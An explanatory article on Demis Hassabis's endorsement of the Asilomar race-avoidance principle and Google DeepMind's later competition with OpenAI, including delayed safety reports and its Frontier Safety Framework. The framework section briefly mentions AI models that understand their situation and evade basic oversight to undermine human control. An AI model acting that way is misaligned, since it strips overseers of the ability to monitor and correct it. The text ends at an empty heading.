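# Demis Hassabis, the Asilomar race-avoidance principle and Google DeepMind's competition with OpenAI

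## What did Hassabis endorse at Asilomar in 2017?

Demis Hassabis is a British artificial intelligence researcher who co-founded DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. In January 2017 he took part in a conference at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, and signed the 23 principles it produced. Under one of them, Race Avoidance, teams that develop AI should cooperate so that none of them skimps on safety. Hassabis became chief executive of Google DeepMind in 2023, when Google merged his lab with its other main AI group, and he led Google's response to ChatGPT, the chatbot made by its rival OpenAI. He gave up that post on 5 August 2026 to become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Whether his part in the competition fits the principle depends on its content, which is less demanding than the title suggests in some ways and more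 demanding in others.

### The two labs and the conference

Hassabis had been a chess prodigy, a computer game designer and a neuroscientist before he founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. According to Software Engineering Daily's *Demis Hassabis and the Race to Build AI with Sebastian Mallaby* (2026), he believed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was achievable and that its builders should proceed safely and deliberately. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive powers of the human brain. In January 2016 DeepMind unveiled AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and a few months later it beat Lee Sedol, the best player of the previous decade. Metz (2018) recalled in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* that even leading researchers had thought such a program was ten years away.

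OpenAI was just over a year old when the conference met. Elon Musk had helped create it in 2015, and its explicit goal, according to Metz, was to build superintelligence (AI that can outthink people) with safeguards to keep it under control. DeepMind and OpenAI therefore had much the same ambition, and both said they wanted to achieve it safely.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, organised the meeting. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists about 150 attendees and gives the programme. Hassabis gave a talk on the route to human-level AI and sat on two panels. Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke on a panel about AI and law with Kent Walker of Google. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now chief executive of Anthropic, discussed technical safety research on a panel with Legg. Larry Page, Google's co-founder, also attended. The later heads of three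 competing AI companies were therefore all at the meeting that produced the principle, and it would be hard for any of them to claim that the idea was new to him.

Hassabis had put his name to a similar public statement before. Two years earlier, all three DeepMind founders had signed an open letter calling for more research on robust and beneficial AI, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. The Asilomar list also covered how developers should behave towards one another.

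### How the participants agreed on 23 principles

The organisers compiled views from existing reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI and condensed them into a draft. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how that draft became the final list. Before the conference, attendees answered a survey with corrections and additional principles, and the organisers revised the draft heavily. At Asilomar, small breakout groups added several principles, improved others and in some cases produced competing versions of the same one. In a final survey, all attendees then indicated how far they supported each version. Every principle on the final list had the support of at least 90% of participants.

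That is a high level of agreement for a group that included company executives, academic critics of the industry and people who thought AI might end civilisation. The procedure helps to explain it, because several rounds of revision followed by a 90% threshold favour wording that hardly anyone objects to, and general wording draws fewer objections than a specific obligation would. The vote also does not show how Hassabis, or anyone else, answered on a particular principle.

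### The text of principle 5

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) states the Race Avoidance principle in one sentence: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." Corner-cutting here means skipping, shortening or weakening a safety step to release or advance sooner.

The sentence gives teams a collective duty, so a lab that keeps its own testing rigorous but never speaks to its rivals does not "actively cooperate", even though it avoids corner-cutting. The sentence contains no objection to competition or speed. Two labs could release models as fast as they liked and still comply, provided they worked together to maintain safety standards.

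Two other principles help clarify principle 5. Principle 4, on research culture, calls for "cooperation, trust, and transparency" among researchers and developers, which might encourage the more specific cooperation in principle 5. Principle 18 states that "an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." It bears more on Google's later pledge about military AI than on rivalry over chatbots, but it rejects a race more directly than principle 5 does. Principle 5 mentions a race only in its title, and its text calls only for cooperation on safety.

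Under Principle 23, superintelligence should serve widely shared ethical ideals and benefit all humanity "rather than one state or organization". A developer that took this seriously would have less reason to race to build it first, because it could not keep the benefits for itself, though the principle does not specify how to share them.

"Safety standards" is the vaguest phrase in principle 5, and the other principles do little to clarify it. The closest is principle 6, under which AI systems should be safe and secure throughout their working lives, "and verifiably so where applicable and feasible". It doesn't specify a test, a threshold or who would judge the result, so a lab that drops a test can argue that the test was never part of any standard.

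The list also has no means of enforcement. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI January 2017 Newsletter* (2017) presented the principles as material for discussion and "aspirational goals". When California's legislature endorsed them the next year, the institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) said that they set no enforceable policies.

Critics have given this more weight than the organisers did. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, treat the list as self-regulation by an invited group that included the people with most to gain from the technology, and they find several principles vague or inconsistent. Their examples of vagueness come from other parts of the list, but the complaint also applies to principle 5. The essay *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* argues that unless developers disclose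 what they are doing, the public has to trust technology elites both to follow the principles and to settle their ambiguities fairly. This gap is serious for a promise about safety testing, because much of that testing happens inside companies.

### What Hassabis signed, and what he said

Hassabis had signed the principles by August 2018, when the organiser, the Future of Life Institute, put him first in a list of prominent signatories in an item on California, ahead of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Musk. The item does not say when he signed. The institute had published the principles as an open letter on 30 January 2017, according to Cuthbertson (2017), in *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking warn of artificial intelligence arms race*, and within days it counted thousands of signatories, so he probably signed early.

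Hassabis signed the full list of principles as an individual. According to the same item, "AI research leaders" at DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI endorsed them. Endorsements by individuals do not show that any of those companies adopted the principles as policy, and Hassabis's signature did not bind Google.

His remarks at the conference are better evidence of what he thought about racing in particular. On 7 January he joined Musk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and six others on a panel about what would happen if people built human-level AI. The blogger Rufo Guerreschi later transcribed parts of the discussion in *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance*. The transcription has many typing errors, so its sense is more reliable than its exact words.

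When asked for a core challenge to work on immediately, Hassabis named coordination. He wanted to avoid a "harmful race to the finish, where corner cutting starts happening". He said developers drop safety work because it doesn't make a system more capable and may even hold it back a little. He expected the problem to be large globally, and hard once national governments were involved. He also thought people had given too little attention to how many advanced AIs there should be and who would set their goals.

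According to Guerreschi, Hassabis suggested as a remedy that the most capable developers agree on safety protocols or procedures, or perhaps agree to verify their systems even if that took three years. This is more demanding than principle 5, which he signed, because a three-year check would mean several labs holding back together, and the principle doesn't mention that.

On the same panel, Bostrom thought the overall speed of AI progress would be hard to change because first-mover advantages were so large. He hoped instead that the leading developer would be far enough ahead to slow down for a few months at the end of development. That plan needs no agreement between rivals, but it fails if a second lab is close behind.

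### Why the principle is hard to keep

To illustrate the difficulty, suppose two labs are about to release competing models, and each must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to test fully or cut testing short. The numbers below are invented and represent how good each outcome is for each lab, all things considered, with Lab A's figure first.

| | Lab B tests fully | Lab B cuts testing |
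|---|---|---|
| **Lab A tests fully** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Lab A cuts testing** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Lab B tests fully, Lab A gets 3 by testing fully and 4 by cutting testing, because it reaches the market first. If Lab B cuts testing, Lab A gets 0 by testing fully and 1 by cutting. Lab A therefore does one point better by cutting whatever Lab B does, and the same is true for Lab B. Both labs cut and get 1 each, although both would have gotten 3 if they had tested fully. This can happen even if neither lab is reckless or misunderstands the danger. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma.

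People who discussed the principle in 2017 described much the same incentives as the table. *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) quotes Musk, who thought companies more or less had to race because a competitor would otherwise "crush" them. The psychologist Joshua Greene was harsher. In his view, a developer that cuts corners puts its private good above the public good and raises everyone's risk to improve its own chances. The two descriptions are compatible, since the table shows both the pressure Musk describes and the harm to others, most of whom are not players in it.

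A penalty makes testing the better choice if it is large enough and likely enough. Suppose an inspector has probability *q* of catching a lab that cuts testing, and a lab that is caught loses *F* points. Cutting yields 4 − *qF* against a rival that tests and 1 − *qF* against a rival that cuts, so testing is better in both cases once *qF* is greater than 1. A penalty of 2 works only if the inspector catches more than half of offenders, while a penalty of 5 works if the inspector catches more than one in five. The computer scientist Susan Craw told Conn she doubted that anyone could police the principle except through people accepting it, which in these terms means she expected *q* to be close to zero.

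Verification can help even without a fine, if it comes before release. When each lab can see whether the other has finished its tests, it can keep testing for as long as its rival does. A lab that cuts testing no longer gets 4, because its rival will do the same, so the choice is between 3 for both and 1 for both. This is roughly what Hassabis proposed on the panel. A long check sets a lab back badly if it waits alone, but much less if its competitors wait too.

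Repetition works in a similar way. Labs release one model after another, so a lab that cuts corners today may face a rival that does the same from then on. If a lab values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, testing forever is worth 3/(1 − *d*), and cutting corners once, followed by mutual cutting, is worth 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Testing is at least as good when *d* is one third or more, which is not a demanding condition for a company that expects to be in business in five years. But the argument assumes that there is always a next round. If a lab believes that whoever reaches AGI first wins for good, the last round outweighs all the others and the threat of retaliation no longer deters it, so ordinary business reasons for restraint are weakest in a "race to the finish".

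The payoffs can also change. John Havens of the engineering body IEEE argued to Conn that careful safety work earns trust and leads to better products. If he is right, and cutting corners against a careful rival brings in only 2.5 points instead of 4, a lab does best to test as long as it expects the other to test. If instead the payoff when both cut corners falls to, say, −1 each, because two badly tested models would probably cause a disaster that hurts both companies, a lab facing a careless rival prefers to test and accept 0, although it would still be tempted to cut corners against a careful one. A long lead, as in Bostrom's plan, raises that 0, since the leader has time to test while others hurry.

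In reality, there are also more than two labs. A third developer outside any agreement can gain by cutting corners on safety while the others wait. In the same discussion, the philosopher Susan Schneider warned about countries and companies with a stake in secrecy, and Conn asked how labs could check one another's work without giving away trade secrets. The principle Hassabis signed doesn't address either point.

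Because the principle sets no standard for judging a lab's conduct, the fairest way to judge it is to compare what the lab had promised or normally did before a release with what it then did. For Hassabis's record after 2017, this means asking whether his lab sped up because of a rival, whether it lowered a safety standard, and whether it actively cooperated with competitors to keep standards up. The text of principle 5 covers standards and cooperation, but only its title, Race Avoidance, suggests that speeding up to match a rival might itself be a breach.

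## Why did he then lead Google's answer to ChatGPT?

Google had already decided to compete with OpenAI when it put Hassabis in charge of its AI work in April 2023. In public he welcomed the job as a chance to build products and get closer to AGI. By 2025 he was saying he would have preferred to keep the technology in the lab for longer.

### From ChatGPT to the merger

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A few weeks earlier Hassabis had told TIME, "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things." Perrigo (2025) recalled in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* that Hassabis had also compared some people in his field to experimenters who don't realise they are holding dangerous material.

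In December 2022 the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT, fearing that chatbots would draw people away from Google's search engine. On 6 February 2023 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, announced a rival chatbot called Bard, and Google opened it to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March. Bard ran on a language model from Google's own research division rather than DeepMind, which was still a separate company within Alphabet. Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, sounded much as he had in November. Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* (2023) reports that he said in early March that developers had to be both "brave" and responsible in weighing benefits and risks "every time" before a release.

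On 20 April Pichai merged DeepMind with Google Brain and made Hassabis chief executive of the combined lab. He expected the merger to "significantly accelerate our progress in AI" (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*). Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, gave up management and became chief scientist. The two groups worked eight time zones apart, and many observers expected the merger to fail, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026).

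The merger also changed DeepMind's purpose. Under the terms of the 2014 sale, it had pursued general AI and scientific discovery, and Google had never required it to build its own business. Now it had to supply the models that Google's main products would depend on.

### Gemini and the second "code red"

The merged lab released its first Gemini models on 6 December 2023, and Bard began using one of them the same day. In February 2024 Google renamed the chatbot Gemini as well.

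Google reorganised twice more to increase speed. In April 2024 Pichai announced structural changes "to improve velocity and execution" in *Building for our AI future*. That October Google moved the Gemini app team into Google DeepMind. Google's *The AI opportunity* gave "fast deployment" of new models as one reason. From then on Hassabis ran both the research and the consumer product that competed most directly with ChatGPT.

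By late 2025 Google had caught up. It released Gemini 3 in November, and in early December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" of his own and told staff to put improving ChatGPT ahead of other projects. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby, who published a biography of Hassabis in 2026, told Axios that the big surprise was how effectively "Google plus Demis counterpunched" (*How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*). On a podcast in April 2026, Hassabis attributed the lab's faster pace to Google Brain's computing resources, DeepMind's research culture and a return to working like a start-up, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* (2026).

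### Delays, departures and a new job

The lead did not last. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel prize with Hassabis for the protein-folding program AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Alphabet's shares fell nearly 7% in a day, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng's *Ninety percent of modern AI breakthroughs came from us* (2026). Hassabis replied at an event in Cannes that his lab still had the broadest range of research talent in the industry.

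Google had also planned to launch its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, in June, but in early August it was still months behind schedule. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that company sources partly blamed low morale, and several employees said publicly that they had resigned over a deal allowing the Pentagon to use Google's technology. Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) described Google as trying to catch up for the second time in four years.

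Hassabis gave up the chief executive's post on 5 August, as Google announced in Pichai and Hassabis (2026), *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. He told staff that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he was handing over daily operations to have "time and space to focus on the big picture" and to influence what came next. Pichai wrote that the two had long been discussing a role in which Hassabis could focus fully on "actively shaping the future of AGI", according to Euronext's *Google shakes AI leadership, DeepMind chief shifts role*. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over as senior vice president, reporting to Pichai. Dean left the same day to found a company.

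Outsiders mostly read the change as a sign of trouble, and Alphabet's shares fell by around 5%, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) noted that Google had not attributed the move to late models. A source in the same article gave a less dramatic explanation, that Kavukcuoglu had been more formally involved than Hassabis in recent releases. In Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026), a former employee said that people rarely saw Hassabis in the Gemini area of the London office. If these accounts are right, he had stepped back from the daily competition some time before August, and the announcement made it official. That fits his stated reason, but the delays may still have hastened the change.

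Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pulled ahead of Google with powerful new models by the time Hassabis stepped aside, but that Google had its own chips, a cloud business and very profitable products to pay for catching up. His memo cited Gemini 4, then unreleased, as a sign of progress, and Google had released it by late October.

### What he said in 2023

Hassabis discussed the merger at length in an interview with The Verge on 10 July 2023, *Inside Google's big AI shuffle* (Patel, 2023). Patel suggested that Google had merged its labs because of the upheaval ChatGPT had caused. Hassabis accepted the timeline but called the connection "more indirect". He said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all had language models of roughly the same ability before ChatGPT, and that the public's appetite for them had surprised the companies. This convinced him and his colleagues that AI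 was ready for use outside the laboratory and that Google should concentrate its efforts. He also denied that Pichai had simply imposed the merger, and said the leaders involved had discussed it.

Hassabis was "very excited" about building products, partly because a useful assistant would need planning, memory and reasoning, abilities he also considered vital for AGI. When Patel asked about Google's competitive advantage, he called himself "an incredibly competitive person" and said that his researchers wanted to be first, and to do the work "responsibly and boldly".

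Hassabis was blunter in private. Mallaby's biography, *The Infinity Machine*, draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with him, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. *Book review*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, quotes the biography as having him say "This is wartime" five months after ChatGPT came out, and that OpenAI and Microsoft had "literally parked the tanks on the lawn". That would have been late April 2023, within days of the merger. TBPN Digest, summarising an interview with Mallaby, dates a very similar remark to the week ChatGPT went viral. The book's date is probably more reliable. If the earlier date is right, Hassabis saw the competition as a war months before he was leading Google's response.

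The private remark is hard to reconcile with "more indirect". In July 2023, Hassabis had good reasons to present the merger as a response to maturing technology, since he had to unite two proud research groups and would not have wanted to appear panicked by OpenAI. Where the accounts differ, the private one is probably the better guide to his motives.

### What he has said since

Hassabis told the Guardian in August 2025 that if the choice had been his, "we would have left it in the lab for longer". He would have liked to do more work like AlphaFold first, and perhaps cure cancer. In June 2026, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he said that AGI was arriving in "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history and worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading labs.

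His remarks to TIME before ChatGPT suggest that he did not invent this regret after the event. So does his statement that Google had comparable models and had not released them to the public. Mallaby's history also supports his account. AI companies had been fairly cautious about releases before ChatGPT, and OpenAI hurried its chatbot out because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch one, according to *Book review*. Mallaby wrote that "the incentives for gradualism crumbled" once consumers had embraced the chatbot.

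The later account, however, omits the enthusiasm of July 2023 and explains only part of Google's response. After ChatGPT's release, Hassabis could no longer keep chatbots in the laboratory, because the public would have them whatever Google did. But he and Pichai could still choose how soon to release each new Gemini model over the next three years, and whether to reorganise twice more to go faster.

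Another of his explanations, which predates ChatGPT, is that frontier research needs Google's money and computing power. He told Patel that DeepMind joined Google in 2014 because it could see it would need far more computing power, and he listed pooled resources among the reasons for the merger. This is a good reason to do AI research inside a very large company, but he did not always find it sufficient. Mallaby told Axios that Hassabis and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman once got the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards making DeepMind independent again, and that their lawyers and bankers pressed Google for three years to let it go. OpenAI and Anthropic have since shown that a lab outside a technology giant can raise enough money to compete, even if it is difficult.

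Google's wealth also weakens the case that he had to hurry. When Axios asked him at Davos in January 2026 whether he felt pressure to earn money through things like advertising, he said that his lab felt no immediate pressure to make "knee-jerk decisions". OpenAI was then projecting a loss of $14 billion for the year, so Google was in a much better financial position to release a model a few months late. The share price falls of June and August 2026 suggest that investors limited that freedom somewhat, but such falls do not threaten Google's survival the way running out of cash threatens a start-up.

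### Would Google have raced without him?

Google would almost certainly have raced OpenAI without Hassabis, because it was already doing so. It declared its "code red", announced Bard and opened it to the public before he had any authority over its chatbots. Before the merger, Google staff were already saying that the company was rushing out AI products to catch up with ChatGPT, according to Alba and Love. Pichai announced the merger and set its aim. If Hassabis had declined, Google would still have had a search business to defend and the research division that developed the transformer, the design behind the leading chatbots.

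The events of August 2026 support the same conclusion, though less strongly than they seem to. Axios reported that on the day Hassabis stepped aside, Pichai told staff that "we have to accelerate all this work", and Kavukcuoglu asked for "absolute intention and velocity". Google released Gemini 4 within three months. However, the lab had been building that model under Hassabis, who remained its chair, and the competition was far more entrenched by then than in early 2023.

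But without Hassabis, Google might have competed less well. Its first chatbot lagged behind ChatGPT, and the merged lab took more than two years to alarm OpenAI. Mallaby gives Hassabis much of the credit and says people had underestimated his competitive side. If Mallaby is right, Hassabis made the race closer, and OpenAI responded by pushing harder. Hassabis's defenders can reply that a different chief executive might have been just as fast and less careful. Nobody can know what that person would have done, so the reply depends on how careful Hassabis's lab was in practice.

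Hassabis could also have stayed with scientific projects like AlphaFold, or left, as Dean did in 2026. Dean told the New York Times that his new company might make decisions that weren't purely in its financial interests. According to TBPN Digest, Mallaby believes Hassabis stayed because he is too competitive to walk away from the fight. Mallaby told Axios that the classic criticism of Hassabis is that he is so consumed with winning and with being the person who brings AI to the world that it distorts DeepMind's mission. He added that this is typical of successful founders.

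### Does the argument from influence justify any pace?

The most ambitious reason for competing is that a careful lab at the frontier can shape how AGI arrives. Hassabis hinted at this in July 2023, when Patel asked how he could compete for a market after signing a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. He called it "a creative tension" and said Google was trying to be bold and responsible and to serve as a role model. By April 2026 he was putting the larger aim first. Ahmed (2026), in *Forget the chatbot wars*, quotes him as having a "gnawing feeling" that getting AGI "safely over the line for humanity" mattered much more than the commercial race.

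In DeepMind's early years, Hassabis hoped to manage the dangers of AI by gathering the best developers into a single team, sometimes likened to the Manhattan Project, according to *Book review*. With only one team, there would be no race. The founding of OpenAI ended that hope and left him with the weaker plan of being one careful competitor among several.

Whether the weaker plan makes sense depends on how much risk the competition itself adds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that if a careful lab stays out, a less careful rival builds AGI with a 10% risk of disaster. If the careful lab competes, it has an even chance of building AGI first, with a risk of only 6%, so the average risk is 8%. But competition makes both labs hurry, which adds some further risk, *r*, whoever wins. Competing therefore makes the world safer only if *r* is below 2 percentage points. If the lab is mistaken and is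 no more careful than its rival, the risk is 10% plus *r*, and competing makes things worse however small *r* is.

Any lab can believe that it is the most careful one. OpenAI's founders wanted safeguards against a dangerous superintelligence, and Musk turned against DeepMind partly because he feared AI under the control of a large corporation. At most one lab can be the most careful, so most labs that rely on this argument must be wrong about themselves. A lab can also always improve its chance of finishing first by going faster, which increases *r*. To work as a justification, the argument would need a limit, such as a level of risk at which the lab would slow down even if that meant losing its place.

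These numbers somewhat overstate the case against Hassabis, because Google was going to compete anyway. *r* should therefore include only the haste he added compared with whoever else would have run the lab. He probably did add some, judging by OpenAI's reaction to Gemini 3. Hurrying to improve a chatbot does not necessarily make it more dangerous, but it leaves less time to check whether it is.

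Hassabis could also argue that no single lab could have stopped the race. Mallaby leans towards thinking it was inevitable, and his book includes the view that competition between the United States and China made it almost impossible to restrain the American companies. *Book review* disagrees, because hostile states have cooperated over nuclear weapons and because Mallaby's own history traces the race to Musk and Altman, for reasons that seem to have nothing to do with China. The review's argument is stronger on how the race began than on whether anyone could have ended it by 2023, when several well-funded companies had comparable models.

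Hassabis further complicated the argument in August 2026, when he gave up running a frontier lab so that he could have more influence over AGI. This suggests that by then he thought managing Google's competition with OpenAI day to day was limiting that influence. But he may have needed those three years leading it to get governments and rival companies to listen to him.

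## Did the competition make Google DeepMind cut corners on safety?

Competition led Google to plan faster safety reviews in early 2023, and two years later Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety report it had promised. Neither episode proves that the company skipped a safety test. Google planned the faster reviews before the April 2023 merger, when Hassabis had no authority over its chatbots, but he ran the lab that made Gemini 2.5 Pro.

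### Google before the merger

In January 2023 the New York Times described an internal presentation on how Google would release AI products sooner. Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take. Through a fast-track process called the "Green Lane", it would push the employees who check that products are fair and ethical to approve them more quickly. It also wanted to find ways for the teams developing AI to conduct their own reviews.

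Self-review may have been a more serious change than faster review, because a team has a strong incentive to approve its own product, while even a hurried independent reviewer can reject it. "Recalibrate" almost certainly meant accepting more risk, since the aim was speed. Altman read it that way and called the news disappointing. He promised that OpenAI would "continually decrease the level of risk" it accepted as its models grew more powerful, a promise that was easier to make because OpenAI was ahead.

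This plan is the most direct evidence that competition changed Google's attitude to safety, because it was a response to ChatGPT and was openly about risk. But a plan doesn't show which checks, if any, the reviewers then dropped.

Before Bard's launch that March, some employees called it "worse than useless" and "a pathological liar", according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Silicon Republic's *Alphabet creates new Google DeepMind unit by merging AI research teams* (2023). This was partly a safety complaint, because a chatbot that invents facts can hurt people who rely on it. It was also a complaint about quality, and ChatGPT invented facts too.

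TIME published Hassabis's pre-ChatGPT interview in the same month as the Green Lane report. In it he urged competitors to be more cautious and said that with very powerful technologies "we need to be careful". He was not commenting on Google's plan, but his advice now conflicted with his parent company's policy. When he took over the merged lab in April, he wrote that it needed "greater speed" and had to "simplify the way we make decisions". For two newly merged research groups, that could mean fewer committees, not necessarily fewer safety checks.

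### The missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) describes three promises Google had made by 2025 to report publicly on its models. At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish reports, including safety evaluations, for all major public releases that advanced the state of the art. That October it accepted a similar code from the G7 group of large economies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it promised "public transparency" about how it carried out its safety commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial information. It also promised to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders took part in assessing its models.

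Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. A spokesperson told Fortune on 2 April that the lab had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming". Google regarded the release as "experimental", according to a summary of TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025). A six-page card appeared about three weeks after the release, and a longer report followed in late June.

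Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro "meager". Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, reported that he saw two possible explanations. Google might have released the model before it finished testing, which would be the most serious kind of corner-cutting. Or it might have finished testing but withheld the results until all its users had the model, which would break a promise of openness but not weaken the testing. Google's statement supports the second explanation, though outsiders had only the company's word for it. The company said that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

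On 29 August 2025, 63 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust" and a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments. Their *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) was organised by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. They said that Google had released the model without a safety report, that the later card had no substantive detail about outside testing, and that Google had refused to tell journalists whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested the model. They rejected the defence that the release was "experimental", arguing that a company has deployed a model once anyone on the internet can use it. They asked Google DeepMind to adopt that definition of deployment, publish a timetable for future safety reports, and name each model's outside testers and the dates of their tests.

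*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) quoted a company spokesperson's reply that Google DeepMind was fulfilling its commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, underwent "rigorous safety checks, including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers". The statement confirmed U.K. AISI's involvement five months after Gemini 2.5's release, but gave no dates or findings.

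The parliamentarians were right about the "experimental" label, because the White House pledge covered major public releases and this was plainly one. Their case under the Seoul commitments is a little weaker. They had to ask for a timetable, which suggests that the commitments lacked one. They also had no evidence that the tests themselves were poor.

Google's rivals had similar lapses. OpenAI published its safety report on Deep Research weeks late and declined to publish one for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. This makes Google's lapse look more ordinary, but it is a poor defence because, under the Race Avoidance principle, developers should keep one another from cutting corners on safety.

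### Did reporting improve?

The table counts from the first public or preview release to the first published safety report or model card.

| Model | Release | Safety report | Gap in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 | 6 December 2023 | 6 December 2023 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15 February 2024 (limited preview) | 15 February 2024 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | December 2024 (experimental) | After 3 April 2025 | More than 90 |
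| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 (experimental) | By 17 April 2025 | At most 23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | February 2026 | Less than 28 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | May 2026 | Less than 31 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | 13 October 2026 (summary) | 0 |

Google DeepMind's reporting lapsed in the winter of 2024–25 and then recovered. A copy of its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) was online hours before the model. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) and *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) give only the month of publication, so the gap between each model's release and its card could be anywhere from zero to about four weeks.

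On the day of Gemini 4 Argon's public release, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described Google's approach to safety. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), dated the same month, runs to more than 90 pages. It has separate sections on independent outside testing for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and manipulation. The parliamentarians had found that the 2.5 Pro card gave too little detail about outside testing.

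Google also held back Argon, which it announced on 30 September 2026 but at first gave only to a restricted group because of safety concerns, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The delay was only two weeks, but Google was months behind its rivals and had a strong commercial reason to skip it. Kavukcuoglu, Hassabis's successor, deserves most of the credit.

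The long delay to Gemini 3.5 Pro earlier that year is much weaker evidence of caution, because Google kept releasing smaller models in the meantime. Shao (2026) counted four such releases in 106 days (*Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*).

### What the Frontier Safety Framework commits the company to

Google DeepMind has had written rules for its most capable models since May 2024. Version 3.1 of the rules, dated 17 April 2026, was still the newest in late September, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*.

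Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is based on five "critical capability levels", abilities that could raise the risk of severe harm if the company took no precautions. Three cover help with weapons of mass destruction, help with cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation. The other two cover AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the higher of these two when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. Version 3.1 added two lower levels for significant but less than severe harm. One of these applies to models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out that they could undermine human control.

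The process works as follows:

1. Before the first external release of a new frontier model, the company tests how close it is to each level. It may skip this for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers.
2. If the model crosses an alert threshold, set slightly below a critical level, staff analyse the risk and prepare a response.
3. If the model reaches a critical level, the company adds safeguards, tests them and writes a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.
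4. The company releases the model only after an internal governance body accepts that argument.

The framework also recommends how strongly to protect a model against theft. If a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company "aims" to inform the relevant authorities, which is weaker than a promise.

Some of these commitments depend on what rivals do. When judging whether the risk of misuse is acceptable, Google DeepMind may consider that another company's public model is just as capable and less well protected, since its own release would then add little danger. It may also accept less security than the framework recommends if its security matches that of similar models at other companies.

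This rule is reasonable for a single company, because stricter safeguards on Gemini will not stop criminals who can already get what they need from a rival's chatbot. But if every lab applies the same rule, one careless release lowers the standard for all of them, and each can then cite the others as a reason not to raise it. In the testing game described earlier, a written rule like this permits a lab to cut testing once its rival has.

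Google DeepMind also argues in the framework that some protections work only if the whole industry adopts them. That is a good argument for the cooperation that principle 5 requires, but the framework does not oblige the company to seek an agreement with its rivals.

An outside assessment, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the new version an improvement, mainly because of its lower warning levels and stricter security. It also called the governance section thin and found that the framework still relied on internal judgement with little external accountability. The company both defines acceptable risk and decides whether it has met that standard.

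### How outside experts grade the lab

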